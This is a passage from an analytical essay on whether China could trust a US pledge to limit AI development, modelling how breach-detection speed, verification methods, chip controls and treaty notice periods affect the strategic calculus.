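A secret project would probably move more slowly than an open one, because it would have to hide its chips and recruit few people. If secrecy raised the horizon's doubling time from four months to eight, six months of cheating would multiply the horizon by about 1.7 instead of 2.8. The gap could also keep growing after China discovered the breach, if more capable systems helped American researchers work faster. A horizon 2.8 times as long does not mean 2.8 times the military power, so the calculation shows how quickly a delay in detection could matter but cannot show whether the lead would be decisive.

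Faster detection also reduces what China would lose by trusting the wrong promise. Suppose that China values a lasting mutual limit at 60 and no agreement at 40, as the neighbour did in the example of the growing navy. If B is the value to China of a pledge that the United States breaks, and p is the chance that it keeps the pledge, China should accept only if:

60p + B(1 − p) > 40

The table applies this rule to the two beliefs from the earlier model, 0.50 without an exit and 0.30 after an unprovoked one.

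| When China would discover a breach | B | Belief needed | Decision at 0.50 | Decision at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a year | 10 | 0.60 | Refuse | Refuse |
| After six months | 25 | 0.43 | Accept | Refuse |
| Within weeks | 35 | 0.20 | Accept | Accept |

The record changes China's decision only in the middle row. If detection is slow, China should refuse the pledge even if the United States has never left a treaty. China can accept despite a past American exit if detection is fast, because it would lose little before resuming its own work. These figures hold the American temptation to break the pledge at the moderate level in every row. In practice, faster detection would also reduce that temptation, so China's belief in the pledge should rise.

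Better verification could at first make the American record matter more. If breaking the pledge is extremely tempting, China should doubt it whatever the United States has done before. Somewhat better verification might reduce the temptation to a moderate level, and the record would then start to matter. The record would stop mattering again only if verification improved enough to make the temptation low.

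Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six largely independent approaches to checking that states keep to limits on such projects. These include security features built into the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Using several at once would make cheating harder, since a state that had defeated the monitors would still have to keep its engineers quiet. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the necessary technologies do not yet exist or have not been rigorously tested. A government that signed a pledge in December 2026 therefore could not count on all six approaches.

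*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the United States and China could lead a coalition that limits AI development. The agreement would limit the computation used in training and track chips to check compliance. It would also ban some kinds of research, because researchers keep finding ways to get better systems from the same amount of computation. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre much more easily than they can detect a new idea. A state could therefore obey the limit on computation and still build systems more capable than the limit was meant to allow.

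Verification is even harder for the military agreement. An inspector might watch a human approve an attack during an exercise, but a government could remove that step from the software before the next war. The incident channel offers little help with verification, because it relies on each government to report its own incidents. Triolo thinks such a channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protect sensitive information. Inspections of data centres would require much greater access. Guo thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has reduced the chance of AI safety talks, and the same suspicions would make Washington reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

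Detecting a breach also helps China only if China can respond. Suppose inspectors discover an American breach after one month, but China needs another eight months to obtain chips and restart its largest projects. The United States would have nine months alone, enough for about a 4.8-fold increase at the four-month doubling rate. American chip controls could lengthen China's delay and so make good inspections less useful. If Washington wanted Beijing to rely on a verified limit, it might have to let China keep enough computing power to answer a breach, which the controls aim to prevent.

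### Leaving with notice

Even perfect verification would not stop the United States from leaving an AI agreement. It could give notice, comply fully until the notice period ended, and then lawfully resume development. It left the ABM Treaty in this way.

Verification may even make open exit more likely, because a government that expects inspectors to catch it quickly has less to gain from cheating and more reason to leave openly. As inspections improve, China should therefore worry less about whether the United States cheats and more about how often it leaves agreements. The American record of treaty exits would still matter even if Chinese leaders thought undetected cheating was impossible.

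A notice period can reduce the damage from an exit by giving the other side time to prepare. Suppose the United States has everything ready to resume development as soon as the notice period ends, while China needs nine months to restart and begins preparing when it receives the notice. Then:

American head start = China's restart time − notice period

With three months' notice, the United States would gain a six-month head start. This would give it the same factor of about 2.8 as the hidden breach, but without breaking any rule. Nine months' notice would remove the head start. The three months that the United States and Russia accepted in New START might have been enough for missiles, which take years to build, but would be short for a technology that advances this quickly.

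China could also shorten its restart time by keeping chips and staff ready during the agreement. The United States would probably do the same, and American companies would have large data centres at home running their existing models. These preparations would make each side less vulnerable to the other's exit, but would let each abandon the limit more quickly. Negotiators would have to choose between a limit that is slow to undo and one that a distrustful government would accept.

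A long notice period works only if the departing state respects it. The United States has a better record of observing notice periods than of staying in treaties. It gave the required six months' notice before leaving the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that it would remain in an AI treaty for ten years and still expect it to observe the notice period. They should be less confident if a lead in AI seemed decisive, because the United States would then give up far more by restraining itself for another six or nine months than it did in those cases.

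The legal form of a pledge also affects how easily a state can leave it. The Iran deal was a political commitment, so Trump could leave it without the notice that a treaty would have required. A formal AI treaty could include a notice period and rules for inspections during it, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and so support from both parties. The guardrails that Trump announced in November have no published text, so they contain no notice period or inspection rules.
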